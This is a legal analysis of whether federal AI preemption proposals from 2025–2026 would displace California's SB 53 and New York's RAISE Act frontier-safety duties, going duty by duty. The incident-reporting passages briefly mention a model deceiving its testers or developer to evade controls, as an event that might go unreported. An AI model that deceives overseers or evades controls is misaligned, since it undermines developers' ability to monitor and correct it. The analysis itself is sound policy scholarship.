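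Writing the laws to cover developers rather than models does not help the states on this point. A frontier developer is by definition a company that trains AI models, so a law about frontier developers singles out AI as clearly as a law about frontier models does.

The harder cases are laws that do not mention AI but were plainly passed in response to it. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 prohibits copying a performer's voice by any technological means, though the legislature acted because AI had made such copying easy. Other laws predate modern AI but burden it more than they burden other technologies. Bullock found little guidance in court decisions on either kind of law and expects courts to reach different conclusions.

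That uncertainty would also affect an attempt to rewrite SB 53 in general terms. Suppose California required every company with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a plan for preventing its products from killing more than 50 people. Aircraft and chemical makers would have to comply along with AI developers. The statute would not mention AI, but AI would clearly be the reason the legislature passed it, so it is unclear whether a court would classify it as a law regulating AI models.

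The exception in the 2025 clause was harder to meet because it also required equal treatment of comparable technology. In the Senate Commerce Committee memo, opponents called this an "unsolvable paradox". They argued that the bill's definition of AI covered so much software that nothing comparable was left, and that AI usually replaces a person rather than another machine, so the exception would save no state laws. That goes too far, since the same product-liability rules can apply to brakes that respond to a pedal and brakes that respond to an AI system. The objection is much stronger for frontier models. No conventional program writes software, answers medical questions and plans experiments, so a state would struggle to find a comparable product.

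### The argument that developer duties fall outside the clause

SB 53 needs no exception if the clause does not cover it. California's simplest argument is that Congress wrote "models" and "systems", while SB 53 places its duties on developers. In the insurance and severance-pay cases, the Supreme Court drew similar distinctions between the noun a statute used and a closely related one.

Legislators can explicitly preempt rules about companies, as California did in SB 53. A clause in that law preempts city and county laws adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically concern the "regulation of frontier developers with respect to their management of catastrophic risk". Congress could have used similar wording in the 2025 proposal but did not.

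This is weak evidence of what Congress meant, because a different legislature wrote the clause months after the House vote, and people in Sacramento did not consistently observe the distinction. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarized the same provision as "Preemption of local regulation of frontier models". In a July 2025 analysis, the committee's staff had described SB 53 as applying to the foundation models that large developers build and deploy.

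The official digest printed at the front of SB 53 is more awkward for the state. In it, the legislature's lawyers wrote that existing California law "generally regulates artificial intelligence", and their example was a statute that requires developers to post documentation about their training data. A company could argue that if this duty to publish documents regulates AI, then SB 53's publication duties regulate AI models. California could correctly answer that "artificial intelligence" is a broader term than "models" and that a digest is not part of the law, but the digest still shows that "regulate" is a natural word for a disclosure duty on a company.

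California could quote its opponents in return, though the quote would be weak evidence of what SB 53's duties regulate. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told legislators in 2025 that the bill should "focus on model risk, not developer size", but they were objecting to which companies it covered. If those groups later sued, they would have to explain why they now called the law a regulation of models after criticizing it for focusing on developers.

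The verbs in the House version also give the state some support. When a general word follows specific ones, courts often read it as covering only things of the same kind. "Otherwise regulating" would then mean something similar to limiting or restricting, and a duty to publish a report neither limits nor restricts a model. The California Legislature declared that it intended "to create more transparency", and that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care. A challenger would reply that "otherwise" means "in any other way", and that drafters who add verbs to a prohibition usually mean to widen it.

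California's most specific argument concerns internal use. Large frontier developers must report on risks from models they use internally and may never offer to anyone else. Such a model has not obviously "entered into interstate commerce". A company can also become a frontier developer by starting a large training run, before it has a finished model that could enter commerce.

A challenger would answer that developers train and run models on computers in several states and use them to write code for products they sell nationwide. Congress may regulate much local activity that affects interstate commerce, so a judge might read "entered into interstate commerce" as a routine statement of that authority. But "entered into" suggests something that has already happened to the model, and the drafters did not use the broader word "affecting".

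Haykel and Cantwell disagreed about these words at the time. Haykel thought the clause was unlikely to void a New Hampshire law on state agencies' use of AI, because the law did not appear to regulate AI in connection with interstate commerce. Cantwell listed a New Hampshire law on the same subject among those the moratorium would block, reasoning that it would cover commercial AI products that a state buys. On either view, the state has a stronger argument when a model is unreleased than when it has millions of users. California could not have made this argument under the first draft, which had no commerce language.

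### The argument that the clause reaches developers

A company's lawyers would first argue that software cannot obey a statute. Every law that regulates models does so by regulating what people do, so the absence of the word "developers" means little. The anticommandeering rule supports this argument, because a valid preemption clause has to protect the people or companies that deal with models.

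California should concede this point, because it can still argue that not every rule for a company regulates its product. For example, a trucking company must follow both speed limits and pension rules, but only the speed limits regulate its trucks.

The exceptions are a more serious problem for the state. They refer to documentation, civil liability, taxation and fee requirements "on" AI models. A model cannot keep records, answer a lawsuit or pay a tax, so the drafters must have meant to include requirements on companies. They would also have had little reason to mention documentation in an exception unless they thought the main clause covered some documentation rules. The Ninth Circuit drew the same kind of inference about building codes in the Berkeley gas case.

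California could answer that an exception cannot enlarge the clause it limits, and that drafters often list things out of caution. It could add that people routinely speak of requirements "on" a product without meaning every rule for the company that makes it. A cigarette tax is a tax on cigarettes even though a company pays it, but a tax on the company's office building is not. This reply is strong for whistleblower protections, which are not requirements on any model, but weak for a transparency report, which is plainly documentation of a particular model.

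The company would also point out that SB 53 imposes duties only on those who have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's distinction between a law's trigger and its substance gives the state a good answer. If a state required every company that had trained a frontier model to give its workers six weeks of vacation, the trigger would be entirely about models, but the law would regulate vacations. But the distinction doesn't fully help California, because most of SB 53's duties also concern models. The framework has to cover the company's frontier models, and each transparency report describes one of them.

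Finally, if the clause never covered duties on developers, it would have almost no effect, because a state can rewrite nearly any rule about a model as a rule about its developer. For example, a state could replace a rule that no model may explain how to make nerve agents with a rule that no developer may release a model that does. The Supreme Court rejected a similar maneuver in the slaughterhouse case. Even Justice Brennan, who ruled for Maine in the severance case, warned that a state could not escape preemption through its choice of labels.

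California's best response is to drop the claim that the clause never bars duties on developers, and argue instead that a law regulates models when it controls how anyone, developer or not, builds, tests, releases or uses them. The clause would still have had a substantial effect under that reading, because it would have blocked SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models and the similar ban in New York's original RAISE Act. It would not have blocked disclosure or employment rules.

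That is a sensible reading of "regulating", and a court might have accepted it if the clause had contained only its first sentence. The word "documentation" in the exceptions makes the reading much harder to defend. A judge who gave the exceptions ordinary weight would probably have concluded that the clause covered most of SB 53. Because courts do not reliably apply a presumption against preemption, California could not have won merely by showing that the text was unclear.

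### What each side assumed in 2025

Most analysts who considered such laws in 2025 assumed that the clause would block them. Haykel wrote that both the House and Senate proposals would curb laws imposing design, documentation or performance requirements on frontier AI, such as SB 1047 and the RAISE Act. Haykel added that the wording, read broadly, could cover laws regulating AI developers and outputs as well as the technology itself.

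Haykel also rated how likely the moratorium was to void individual state laws. Of these, the closest match to SB 53 was AB 2013, a 2024 California statute that requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. Haykel rated it "likely" to be voided because it regulated AI by imposing disclosure requirements on developers. Haykel rated a Wisconsin law on AI-generated political advertisements only "possible", partly because a court might distinguish between regulating AI and regulating its outputs. Haykel did not suggest that AB 2013 could survive on a similar distinction between regulating AI and regulating its developers.

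Cantwell reached the same conclusion about the training-data law and placed it among those that "directly regulate" AI models or systems. Hung read the clause even more broadly, as barring state AI laws entirely, whether or not they conflicted with a federal rule.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, called the proposal "truly gross", Fortune (2025) reported. Nine days after the Senate vote, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) observed in *The State of State AI Law* that pending frontier bills in California, New York and Michigan all set thresholds for the developer as a whole instead of focusing on specific models. They did not present this as a way around federal preemption, and they credited the defeat of the moratorium with returning attention to the states.

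The sponsors' reported remarks support the same conclusion, though they were less specific. Obernolte defended the moratorium as a way to help small companies, and distinguished laws that target AI from laws that do not. SB 53 targets AI. Representative Lori Trahan, who would later write the June 2026 draft with Obernolte, accused the moratorium's supporters of giving technology companies "blanket immunity".

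Opponents of a bill have reason to exaggerate its reach, and judges usually give their warnings little weight. The Senate Commerce Committee memo, for example, predicted that an automated car could drive through a school zone at 90 miles an hour without breaking any enforceable state law. It also claimed that the Supreme Court had made clear that "regulating" includes ordinary lawsuits for damages. The cigarette and pesticide decisions do not go that far, because their holdings on damages claims depended on the word "requirement". But supporters and opponents disagreed little about whether the bill reached frontier safety laws. If a court had consulted the debate, it would have found little support for the view that the bill spared developer duties.

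### How the five kinds of duty would have fared

SB 53 is severable by application as well as by provision, so a court could block a duty for some models and leave it in force for others. Most of the same estimates apply to the RAISE Act because its duties are similar.

| Kind of duty | First draft | House version |
|---|---|---|
| Model releases | Probably preempted | Probably preempted |
| Company documents | Probably preempted | Probably preempted for released models, uncertain for unreleased ones |
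| Internal use of models | Probably preempted | Uncertain |
| Incidents | Uncertain | Uncertain, but better for the state if the model is unreleased |
| Company organization | California's whistleblower rules probably survive; New York's filing and fee rules are uncertain | The same |

Transparency reports are the most exposed to preemption. Each one documents a particular model, and a model that the public can use has entered commerce on any reading. California's reply, drawn from the pesticide decision, is that publishing a report does not oblige the company to change the model. That would be a good answer if the clause covered only design requirements, but the exceptions list documentation alongside design.

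The frontier AI framework is nearly as exposed to the proposal. A company must publish its framework, which is a documentation requirement, and must also follow it, which can limit a model directly. For example, if a company has promised not to release a model that fails a certain test, the state would be enforcing that limit, even though the company chose it. Under the House version, the state might have kept enforcing the parts of the framework that concern the security of unreleased model weights.

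The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is easier to defend than the other document rules, because a company can obey it without building, testing or releasing anything differently. If a court blocked the ban, the attorney general could still try to sue over the same statements under California's general consumer protection law.

The change in wording between May 14 and May 22 might have determined whether the proposal covered summaries of internal risk assessments. The first draft probably covered them because they are documents about models. Under the House version, a judge would have had to decide whether a model used only by the company's own staff has entered interstate commerce. If the company later released the model, that question might become easier, and California would lose its best argument, that the model has not entered interstate commerce, even though the internal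 risks were the same as before.

A court could reasonably decide either way on whether the clause covers incident reports. They resemble Justice Stevens's example of disclosure to an agency more than they resemble a product rule. But the state requires them because of what happened to a model or what the model did, and the clause's list of requirements ends with the catch-all "other".

The 2025 clause posed an unusually serious threat to New York's ownership statement and its charge for the regulator's costs, even though both look like rules about a company. New York enforces both with a ban on developing or deploying frontier models, which explicitly restricts models. The clause also expressly mentioned fees. New York's charge is based on cost, as the exception required, but only large frontier developers pay it, so the state could not easily show that it treated comparable technology the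 same way.

California's whistleblower protections are the least exposed. They govern what an employer may do to an employee, and a company can comply fully without changing, testing or documenting any model. Employees can also enforce them by suing, which the clause may not have barred because it prohibited enforcement by a "State or political subdivision". But the exceptions mention civil liability, which private plaintiffs usually pursue, and this suggests the clause may have covered private suits too.

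The business groups that opposed SB 53 complained that it rewrote whistleblower law "for just one industry", so California could not easily call these protections generally applicable. The state could borrow an argument that Haykel considered for Tennessee's voice law, that a new AI provision only fills a gap in an older general statute. If that failed, employees could still use California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. But the general law protects people who report violations of law, and an AI company can take a dangerous risk without breaking the law.

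## The move from "models" to "development", December 2025 to June 2026

After the Senate removed the ten-year moratorium from the 2025 budget bill, the White House made the next push for preemption. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing two advisers to prepare a legislative recommendation on national AI policy, according to Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*. The order could not itself preempt SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because a president needs authority from Congress to override such laws. Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) advised companies to assume that state AI laws remain enforceable unless federal law or a court ruling expressly preempts them.

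The White House published the recommendations on March 20, 2026, in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They mainly concerned development. The White House wrote that states should not "regulate AI development" because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. It separately recommended that states not penalize developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models.

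Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had already targeted the regulation of developers in December 2025, when her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* outlined a bill that would preempt state regulation of "frontier AI developers related to the management of catastrophic risk". SB 53 uses almost the same words to preempt city and county laws. The provision on developers had disappeared from Blackburn's bill by March 2026, when she released a discussion draft. On preemption, the March edition of the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* contains only a general statement that the bill would not preempt generally applicable laws.

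Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft known as the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. It uses the term "development", as the White House had before it.

### What section 121 would block

Section 121 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would bar states from creating, keeping or enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Unlike the 2025 moratorium, which barred only enforcement, section 121 would also stop states from passing such laws. It would last three years instead of ten.

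The draft defines development as "acts performed or directed by a developer" involving an AI model before its deployment. Its examples include choosing training objectives, training the model, and deciding whether it meets the safety or capability thresholds for deployment. A developer is a person or company that sets those objectives and performs or directs the training.

Under these definitions, the clause covers what companies do. In 2025 California could have argued that Congress had written "models" while SB 53 placed its duties on developers. That argument would barely help the state against section 121, which would stop states from regulating what developers do. California would instead have to argue about timing, about whether a particular duty concerns an act of development, or about the word "specifically".

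The clause also covers many more companies than SB 53, because the definition of a developer has no threshold for computing power or revenue. If the hotel with the booking assistant fine-tuned the underlying model on its own records, it would be the developer of the fine-tuned version. But the draft's federal safety duties apply only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have more than $50 million in annual revenue. A company with $40 million in revenue could train a frontier model without being subject to any of those duties, and section 121 would stop California from regulating how the company trained it.

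The same gap would exist below the computing threshold. If a company trained a new flagship model with fewer than 10^26 operations, it would owe no release report for that model under either SB 53 or the draft. California could lower its threshold today, but under section 121 it could do so only for duties outside development.

The clause has three exceptions. One preserves laws of general applicability and remedies under state common law, so California's public nuisance claim against OpenAI would probably survive. Another preserves state laws on "activities occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model, including laws on how companies offer or use products built on it. The third protects powers that the draft gives states. State attorneys general could choose to receive companies' incident and audit reports, and could sue for federal penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with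 each day of a continuing violation counted separately. If section 121 displaced SB 53's framework duty, California's attorney general could still sue a company over its safety framework, but under federal rules.

The draft pairs preemption with federal duties on developers, which makes it easier to defend than the moratorium against the objection that Congress is simply giving orders to states. The main federal duties would expire on the same day as the preemption clause unless Congress renewed them. SB 53 would probably then become enforceable again without a new vote by the California legislature, because preemption suspends a state law rather than repealing it.

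### "Specifically regulating"

Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that no existing preemption statute contains the phrase "specifically regulating", so judges would have no settled interpretation to rely on. Bullock considers it narrower than "relating to" but broader than "expressly regulates", two phrases that courts know. The CAN-SPAM Act uses "expressly regulates", and it preempts a state law only if the law's text names and regulates the forbidden subject.

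Relying on decisions like the slaughterhouse case, Bullock expects courts to apply a functional test to the new phrase. They would ask whether a law works mainly to regulate development, or whether a company can realistically comply only by changing how it develops its models. If either is true, the clause would probably preempt the law, even if the legislature had called it a deployment rule.

Bullock acknowledges that the federal statutes in those cases had broader wording, which gives states some room to argue. The exception for laws of general applicability already protects laws that do not single out AI, so "specifically" would add nothing if it meant only "singling out AI". A state could therefore argue that the draft preempts only laws aimed at development, not laws that merely affect it. The draft's findings support this reading because they describe the section's purpose as preempting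 state regulation "specifically targeting" model development. The sponsors used the same verb in the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Representative Jay Obernolte's office.

A legal test based on a law's aim would not necessarily be easier for states to pass. If a state banned the sale of any model that had not undergone a particular test before release, a judge could easily conclude that the law was aimed at testing. Drafters also repeat themselves out of caution, so the overlap with the exception may mean very little.

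The choice of test matters less for SB 53 and the RAISE Act than for most other state AI laws. The framework duty in both acts expressly covers how a company decides whether to deploy a model, so it would be vulnerable to preemption even under a facial test. The choice could decide the outcome for a law that never mentions training but is hard to obey without it.

### Does the clause stop at the frontier safety laws?

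Some commentators think that section 121 would preempt only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and future laws like them. Bullock reports this reading and disagrees with it, but calls the exchange it describes "a very reasonable compromise", because the federal duties would replace state duties of the same kind. Some of the draft's transparency provisions copy SB 53 almost word for word. The law firm McGuireWoods also read the preemption fairly narrowly, calling it "important but limited" in *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

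The text is hard to reconcile with an exchange limited to frontier laws. Section 121 refers to "any artificial intelligence model", although the draft defines "frontier model" and "frontier developer" near the beginning and uses both terms throughout its federal duties. The drafters could have used them in the preemption clause too, and they had a precedent in Blackburn's December outline, which limited preemption to frontier developers and catastrophic risk. The sponsors might have intended a narrower clause than they wrote. Bullock suggests that they amend it to make this clear, and expects that most of the AI safety community and some child safety advocates would then drop their opposition.

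Bullock lists several other measures that the clause would "almost certainly" preempt as written. They include AB 2013, California's training-data disclosure law, and a Colorado law that replaced the state's earlier statute on algorithmic bias. They also include some of California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making and a Texas law whose prohibitions include developing an AI system that impersonates a child while describing sexual conduct.

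"Almost certainly" is too strong for at least two of these. A company can publish a summary of its training data without training its model any differently, so AB 2013 does not clearly force a change in development practices, which is Bullock's own test. A challenger would have to show that the law works mainly to regulate development, and that would reopen the dispute over whether disclosure counts as regulation.

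Texas could point out that section 121 concerns the development of models, while the state's prohibition concerns systems. The draft defines a model as a set of "parameter values or weights", the numbers that training produces. Someone could build the prohibited chatbot by giving standing instructions to an existing model, without changing those numbers. Section 121 would not cover that conduct, so the Texas prohibition might survive for chatbots built this way and fail for models trained for the purpose. States can no longer rely on the word "models" to protect rules about companies, but it still gives them a limited argument for rules about software built on top of models.

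The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* attributes the difficulty to the state laws, many of which do not neatly separate development from deployment. One law may regulate both developers and deployers, or require a risk assessment before release because an employer will later use the system to choose job applicants. The forum expects the greatest effect on the three frontier laws and considers the effect on others uncertain. A law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would be easier to preserve than one that requires changes to how they train, test or design the model.

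Suppose a state prohibits chatbots from encouraging users to harm themselves. The rule applies to the chatbot's operator, and only once the public can use the chatbot. If the operator can comply by adding a filter that blocks dangerous replies, the state is regulating a deployed product. But if filters fail too often and only retraining works, the same rule could count as regulating development under Bullock's functional test. Bullock says the clause might or might not preempt many child safety laws of this kind, including one in Idaho. A judge would need evidence about how well filters work, and whether the rule counts as regulating development could change as the technology improved.

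Bullock considered these existing laws less important than those states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. SB 53 and the RAISE Act were meant as a foundation for later laws, and section 121 would prevent states from building on them as AI became more capable. Bullock therefore judged the draft harmful on balance, despite considering its federal safety framework the best yet proposed.

### When development ends

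The draft defines development as what happens before deployment, so the meaning of "deploy" determines how much states could still regulate. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* lists the boundary between development and deployment among the draft's important open questions. The draft defines "deploy" twice, which makes that boundary harder to find.

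For the federal duties, a company deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available "to a third party", unless the third party has access only to help develop or assess it. Section 121 separately defines deploying a model as making it "available for use, copying, or combination with other software". That definition does not mention a third party or exclude access for assessment.

This difference could decide whether states may regulate a company's internal use of its models. When a company gives its engineers a new model to write code with, it has made the model available for use, but not to a third party. Courts often presume that drafters who include a phrase in one section and omit it from another did so on purpose. Under that presumption, the engineers' model is deployed, and a state could require reports on how the company uses it. The draft's provision on internal risk reports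 also supports this interpretation, because it refers to "internally deployed models".

Companies have a serious argument against counting internal use as deployment. A company might use a model internally for months before selling access to it. If development ended on the first day of that use, states could regulate every safety test between that day and the public release. Lending the model to an outside tester might also end the development period, because section 121 lacks the exclusion for assessment. The draft gives evaluation before deployment as an example of development, so a judge would hesitate to adopt a definition that left most of that evaluation to the states.

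A judge could avoid this result by treating internal and public deployment as separate events. States could then require reports on how employees used a model but could not regulate the tests that determined whether the company released it to the public. That would be a sensible compromise, but the definition doesn't clearly provide for it. Adding the words "to a third party" would settle the question in the companies' favor.

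Models already on the market raise a similar problem, because companies often keep training them. Further training changes a model's weights, and the draft defines a model by its weights, so each retrained version is arguably a new model with its own period of development. The draft also treats anyone who fine-tunes an existing model as the developer of the fine-tuned one. A state could still argue that anything a company does to a released model happens after deployment. That argument would be stronger for filters, usage limits and standing instructions, which a company can change without changing the weights.

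### How the California and New York duties would fare

The table below gives the likely result for each main duty, alongside what the draft would require in its place.

| State duty | Would section 121 block it? | Closest federal duty in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Probably, except for parts about released models | A very similar framework, plus outside audits every six months |
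| Summaries of risks from internal use | Uncertain | A confidential reporting channel with no stated deadline |
| Transparency report | Probably not for basic facts; uncertain for risk assessments | A similar report from frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue |
| Critical safety incident report | Probably not for released models; uncertain for unreleased ones | A report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
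| Ownership statement and fee (New York) | Probably not, but New York could not stop a company from developing models without them | None |
| Whistleblower protection (California) | Probably not | Protection mainly for reporting violations of federal law |

The framework is the most exposed to preemption because it mostly covers decisions a company makes before release, and section 121 lists evaluating models and deciding about deployment as part of development. California could still argue that the company chooses its own thresholds. But the draft refers to "applicable" thresholds without specifying who must set them, so a state that penalized a company for ignoring its own threshold would arguably be regulating the decision to deploy.

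Some parts of a framework cover later activities, such as responding to an incident involving a product already in use or protecting its weights from theft. Because SB 53 is severable by application, a court could block the other parts and still let California enforce these.

Whether the duty to summarize risks from internal use survives depends on which meaning of "deploy" a court adopts. If employees' use of a model counts as deployment, the exception protects the duty. If it doesn't, a company would argue that everything it does with an unreleased model happens before deployment. California could reply that using a finished model to write software or run experiments is not "developing" that model in the ordinary sense of the word. This reply is weaker when the company uses the model to help train its successor, because that use is part of developing another model.

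Transparency reports fall almost exactly on the boundary. The report is due by the time a model becomes available, and the exception covers activities "upon or after" deployment. The word "upon" matters because without it, the exception would not cover the report. A company can list a model's release date, languages and intended uses on the day of release without changing how it developed the model, so that part of the report would probably survive.

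Large developers must also publish, at release, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, which covers testing done earlier. A challenger could argue, as in the slaughterhouse case, that the state was using a condition on release to control what happened before it. That argument would be strong if the state required particular tests, but SB 53 requires the company to report the assessments it made. If a court had already blocked the duty to follow a framework, a company that had made no assessments might have little to summarize, and the reporting duty would put less pressure on development.

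Incident reports about released models clearly fall within the exception. For unreleased models, the state would have to rely on the definition of development, which covers acts that a developer performs or directs. A thief who steals a model's weights is not the developer, and neither is a model that deceives its testers. Requiring the company to report such an event does not regulate how it trains or tests models. The company could answer that investigating and reporting the event are themselves acts "with respect to" an unreleased model. The state has the stronger argument, because the word "specifically" suggests that Congress wanted to block rules about building models, not every rule that applies while someone is building one.

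Even if section 121 left New York's incident-reporting rule in force, the draft's own reporting requirements could preempt it. The exceptions provide only that nothing "in this section" preempts certain state laws, so federal duties in other sections could conflict with those laws. New York requires a report within 72 hours, while the federal deadline would usually be 15 days. A company could meet both deadlines by reporting early, so it could not claim that compliance was impossible. It would have to persuade a court that New York's shorter deadline obstructed Congress's purpose, which is difficult when Congress has only set a latest date.

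The two systems would also collect different information. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the federal definition of an incident requires no actual harm, so it would cover some thefts of weights that the state definitions miss. But the federal definition does not mention a model that deceives its developer to evade controls. If a court blocked state reports about unreleased models, companies might not have to report such deception to anyone. The federal agency would also have 180 days to set up its reporting channel, while section 121 does not delay preemption.

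New York's ownership statement and fee regulate a company's paperwork and finances, not its work on a model. But New York enforces them with a ban on developing, deploying or operating frontier models. A court would probably block the ban on developing, because section 121 protects that activity. The court could leave the bans on deploying and operating in force, along with the daily fine for failing to file.

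California's whistleblower protections are the most likely to survive, as they would have been under the moratorium, because firing an employee is not an act "with respect to" a model. A challenger might point out that protecting employees who object to a dangerous training run discourages the company from going ahead with it, but this effect is indirect and would not meet Bullock's test unless the company could comply only by developing its models differently.

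The outcome would matter to employees because the draft offers them less protection. Bullock reads its whistleblower section as protecting only people who report a violation of federal law, whereas SB 53 also protects those who report a serious danger from lawful conduct. The section mentions disclosures protected under the whistleblower law for federal employees, which covers specific dangers to public safety, but it is unclear whether that reference would help private employees. Trahan's office has indicated that it might strengthen the section in a later version.

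## Bills that name developers, July to December 2026

On July 23, 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which is shorter than the June draft of the Great American AI Act and has no whistleblower section. It keeps most of the draft's safety duties but replaces its preemption clause, which would have stopped states from regulating the development of models. Section 9 of the new bill would instead stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting.

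Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, which became H.R. 9925. It went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and in September LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no later action.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the sponsors aimed the clause at "closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples.

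Arguing that SB 53 regulates companies rather than models does not help California against this clause, because a frontier developer is an AI developer on any reading. The earlier dispute over whether disclosure counts as "regulating" also no longer matters, because the clause refers to "obligations" and lists disclosure as one of its subjects. California and New York would have to rely on the word "new" or show that a particular duty falls outside the three subject areas.

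### The three subject areas

Risk transparency means a developer's disclosure of certain information about catastrophic risk, whether to a state, the public or anyone else. The information includes the developer's policies for managing that risk and the methods and results of its tests. It also includes details of a model's characteristics, capabilities, training or deployment, but only if they relate to catastrophic risk.

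This area clearly includes the duty to publish a frontier AI framework, the risk assessments in a transparency report, and the summaries of internal-use risks that large developers send to the state. Under the 2025 moratorium and the June draft, California could have argued that a model used only by a company's own staff had not entered commerce, or was already deployed. Neither argument would help California here, because the clause covers test results whether or not anyone outside the company can use the model.

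Third-party auditing covers assessments of a developer's risk practices by anyone other than the developer. Neither California nor New York requires outside audits, so preempting this area would mainly prevent them from adding an audit requirement like the one California dropped from SB 53 in 2025.

In the July bill, incident reporting covers reports to any government body about "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" or other events that bear on a model's potential to cause catastrophic harm. Every critical safety incident in the two state laws fits one of these descriptions, so incident reports are among the easiest state duties for the bill to preempt. The June draft would probably not have preempted incident reports about released models, since those incidents happen after deployment.

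The first half of the incident description isn't limited to frontier models or catastrophic risk, so it might reach a state law requiring chatbot companies to report cases in which a model gave adults dangerous medical advice. A state could cite the heading, "Frontier AI incident reporting", to argue for a narrower reading, but courts generally use headings to resolve doubts about a text, not to override it.

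Section 9 is still much narrower than the June clause. The phrase "with respect to any Covered Subject Area" limits it as "with respect to the transportation of property" limited the trucking clause. California's training-data disclosure law, AB 2013, would probably survive because its purpose has little to do with catastrophic risk. Most privacy and discrimination rules that affect how companies train models would probably survive too. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, contrasts the bill's preemption of three specific functions with the June draft's blanket approach to development. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent audits of AI companies, welcomed the "narrower preemption" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

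### Who is a developer, and what the exceptions save

Section 9 defines an AI developer as an entity that "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" an AI model, whether for its own use or someone else's. It excludes an entity that is "solely a deployer". The definition has no threshold for computing power, revenue or spending. As under the June draft, a hotel that fine-tuned the model behind its booking assistant would be a developer. States are unlikely, however, to require hotels to report on catastrophic risk.

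The missing threshold matters more for AI companies just below the federal limits. The bill's safety duties apply only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. If a company's largest model took 9×10^25 operations, the company would not have to file a federal report, and section 9 would stop California from lowering its own threshold to require a state report.

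Regulation could widen this gap but not close it. The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who may "increase" the computing, revenue and spending thresholds. The Under Secretary must try to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and must account for advances in efficiency. Those advances let a company build an equally capable model with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the computing threshold, but the bill gives no power to lower it. Kaplan has written that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 already fall below 10^26 operations.

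The exceptions preserve four kinds of state authority:

- generally applicable laws that "do not target artificial intelligence developers";
- rules on how deployers and users use or deploy AI systems, as long as they place no substantive obligations on developers concerning model development, training, evaluation or release;
- laws specifically about protecting minors from harms arising from the use of AI systems;
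- rules on how state governments buy and use AI systems.

The phrase "do not target artificial intelligence developers" resolves part of Bullock's question about generally applicable laws. A statute that mentions AI might still qualify if it treats developers like everyone else. SB 53 can't qualify, because its duties apply only to frontier developers. California based its main argument in 2025 on the decision to regulate companies, but under this wording that decision would weaken its case.

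The exception should protect California's public nuisance claim against OpenAI, but it may not protect every remedy. Section 9 also bars states from enforcing an "order" that imposes new obligations on developers in the covered areas. If California won and a state judge ordered OpenAI to publish regular safety reports, OpenAI could argue that the order targeted an AI developer even though nuisance law does not. California would reply that "order" means an order from an agency or governor, because the word appears beside "regulation", and that a court order is how a state enforces a general law. California has the better reading, but the bill doesn't settle the point.

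The exception for minors has no proviso about developers. A state could therefore require a developer to report cases in which its chatbot encouraged children to harm themselves, even though the same requirement for cases involving adults might be preempted.

The procurement exception would let states indirectly keep some of SB 53. California could refuse to buy AI systems from any company that didn't publish a safety framework meeting the state's standards. This would be weaker than a statute with penalties, because a company could avoid the requirement by giving up state contracts. A challenger might also argue that the state was using its purchases to regulate, but the exception covers laws "governing the procurement" of AI without limiting the conditions a state may set.

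### New compared with what?

The word "new" could exempt SB 53 entirely from the federal bill. The bill doesn't define "new", and an obligation is new only relative to something else.

California would argue that an obligation is "new" only if a state creates it after the federal law takes effect, so California could go on enforcing the obligations it created in 2025. The drafting history gives this reading some support, because courts often assume that drafters change words for a reason. Under the June draft, states could not "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" certain laws. Seven weeks later the same two sponsors changed this to "adopt or enforce", which removed the phrase that most clearly covered existing statutes, and added the word "new".

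A company's lawyers would argue that the word "enforce" shows section 9 reaches existing laws, since a ban on adopting laws would have been enough if it covered only future ones. That argument is fairly weak, because a state might adopt a forbidden law anyway, and a ban on enforcing it would then be useful. Preemption clauses often ban both adopting and enforcing laws, as the airline clause does.

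The sponsors' stated purpose is a bigger problem for California. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act were both already law in July, and the sponsors would have had little reason to write a clause with these laws in mind that didn't cover them. The bill creates a "uniform national standard" to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor from California, also said the bill set uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". The standard would not be uniform if three states kept their own laws. California could answer that "prevent" suggests stopping future laws, and that a summary written by a sponsor's staff isn't part of the statute.

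Under another possible reading, an obligation would be new if it went beyond the federal duties in the FRONTIER Act. The pesticide and meat statutes work roughly this way. A judge who adopted this reading would have to compare the state and federal laws duty by duty. New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports, for example, is the same as the federal one.

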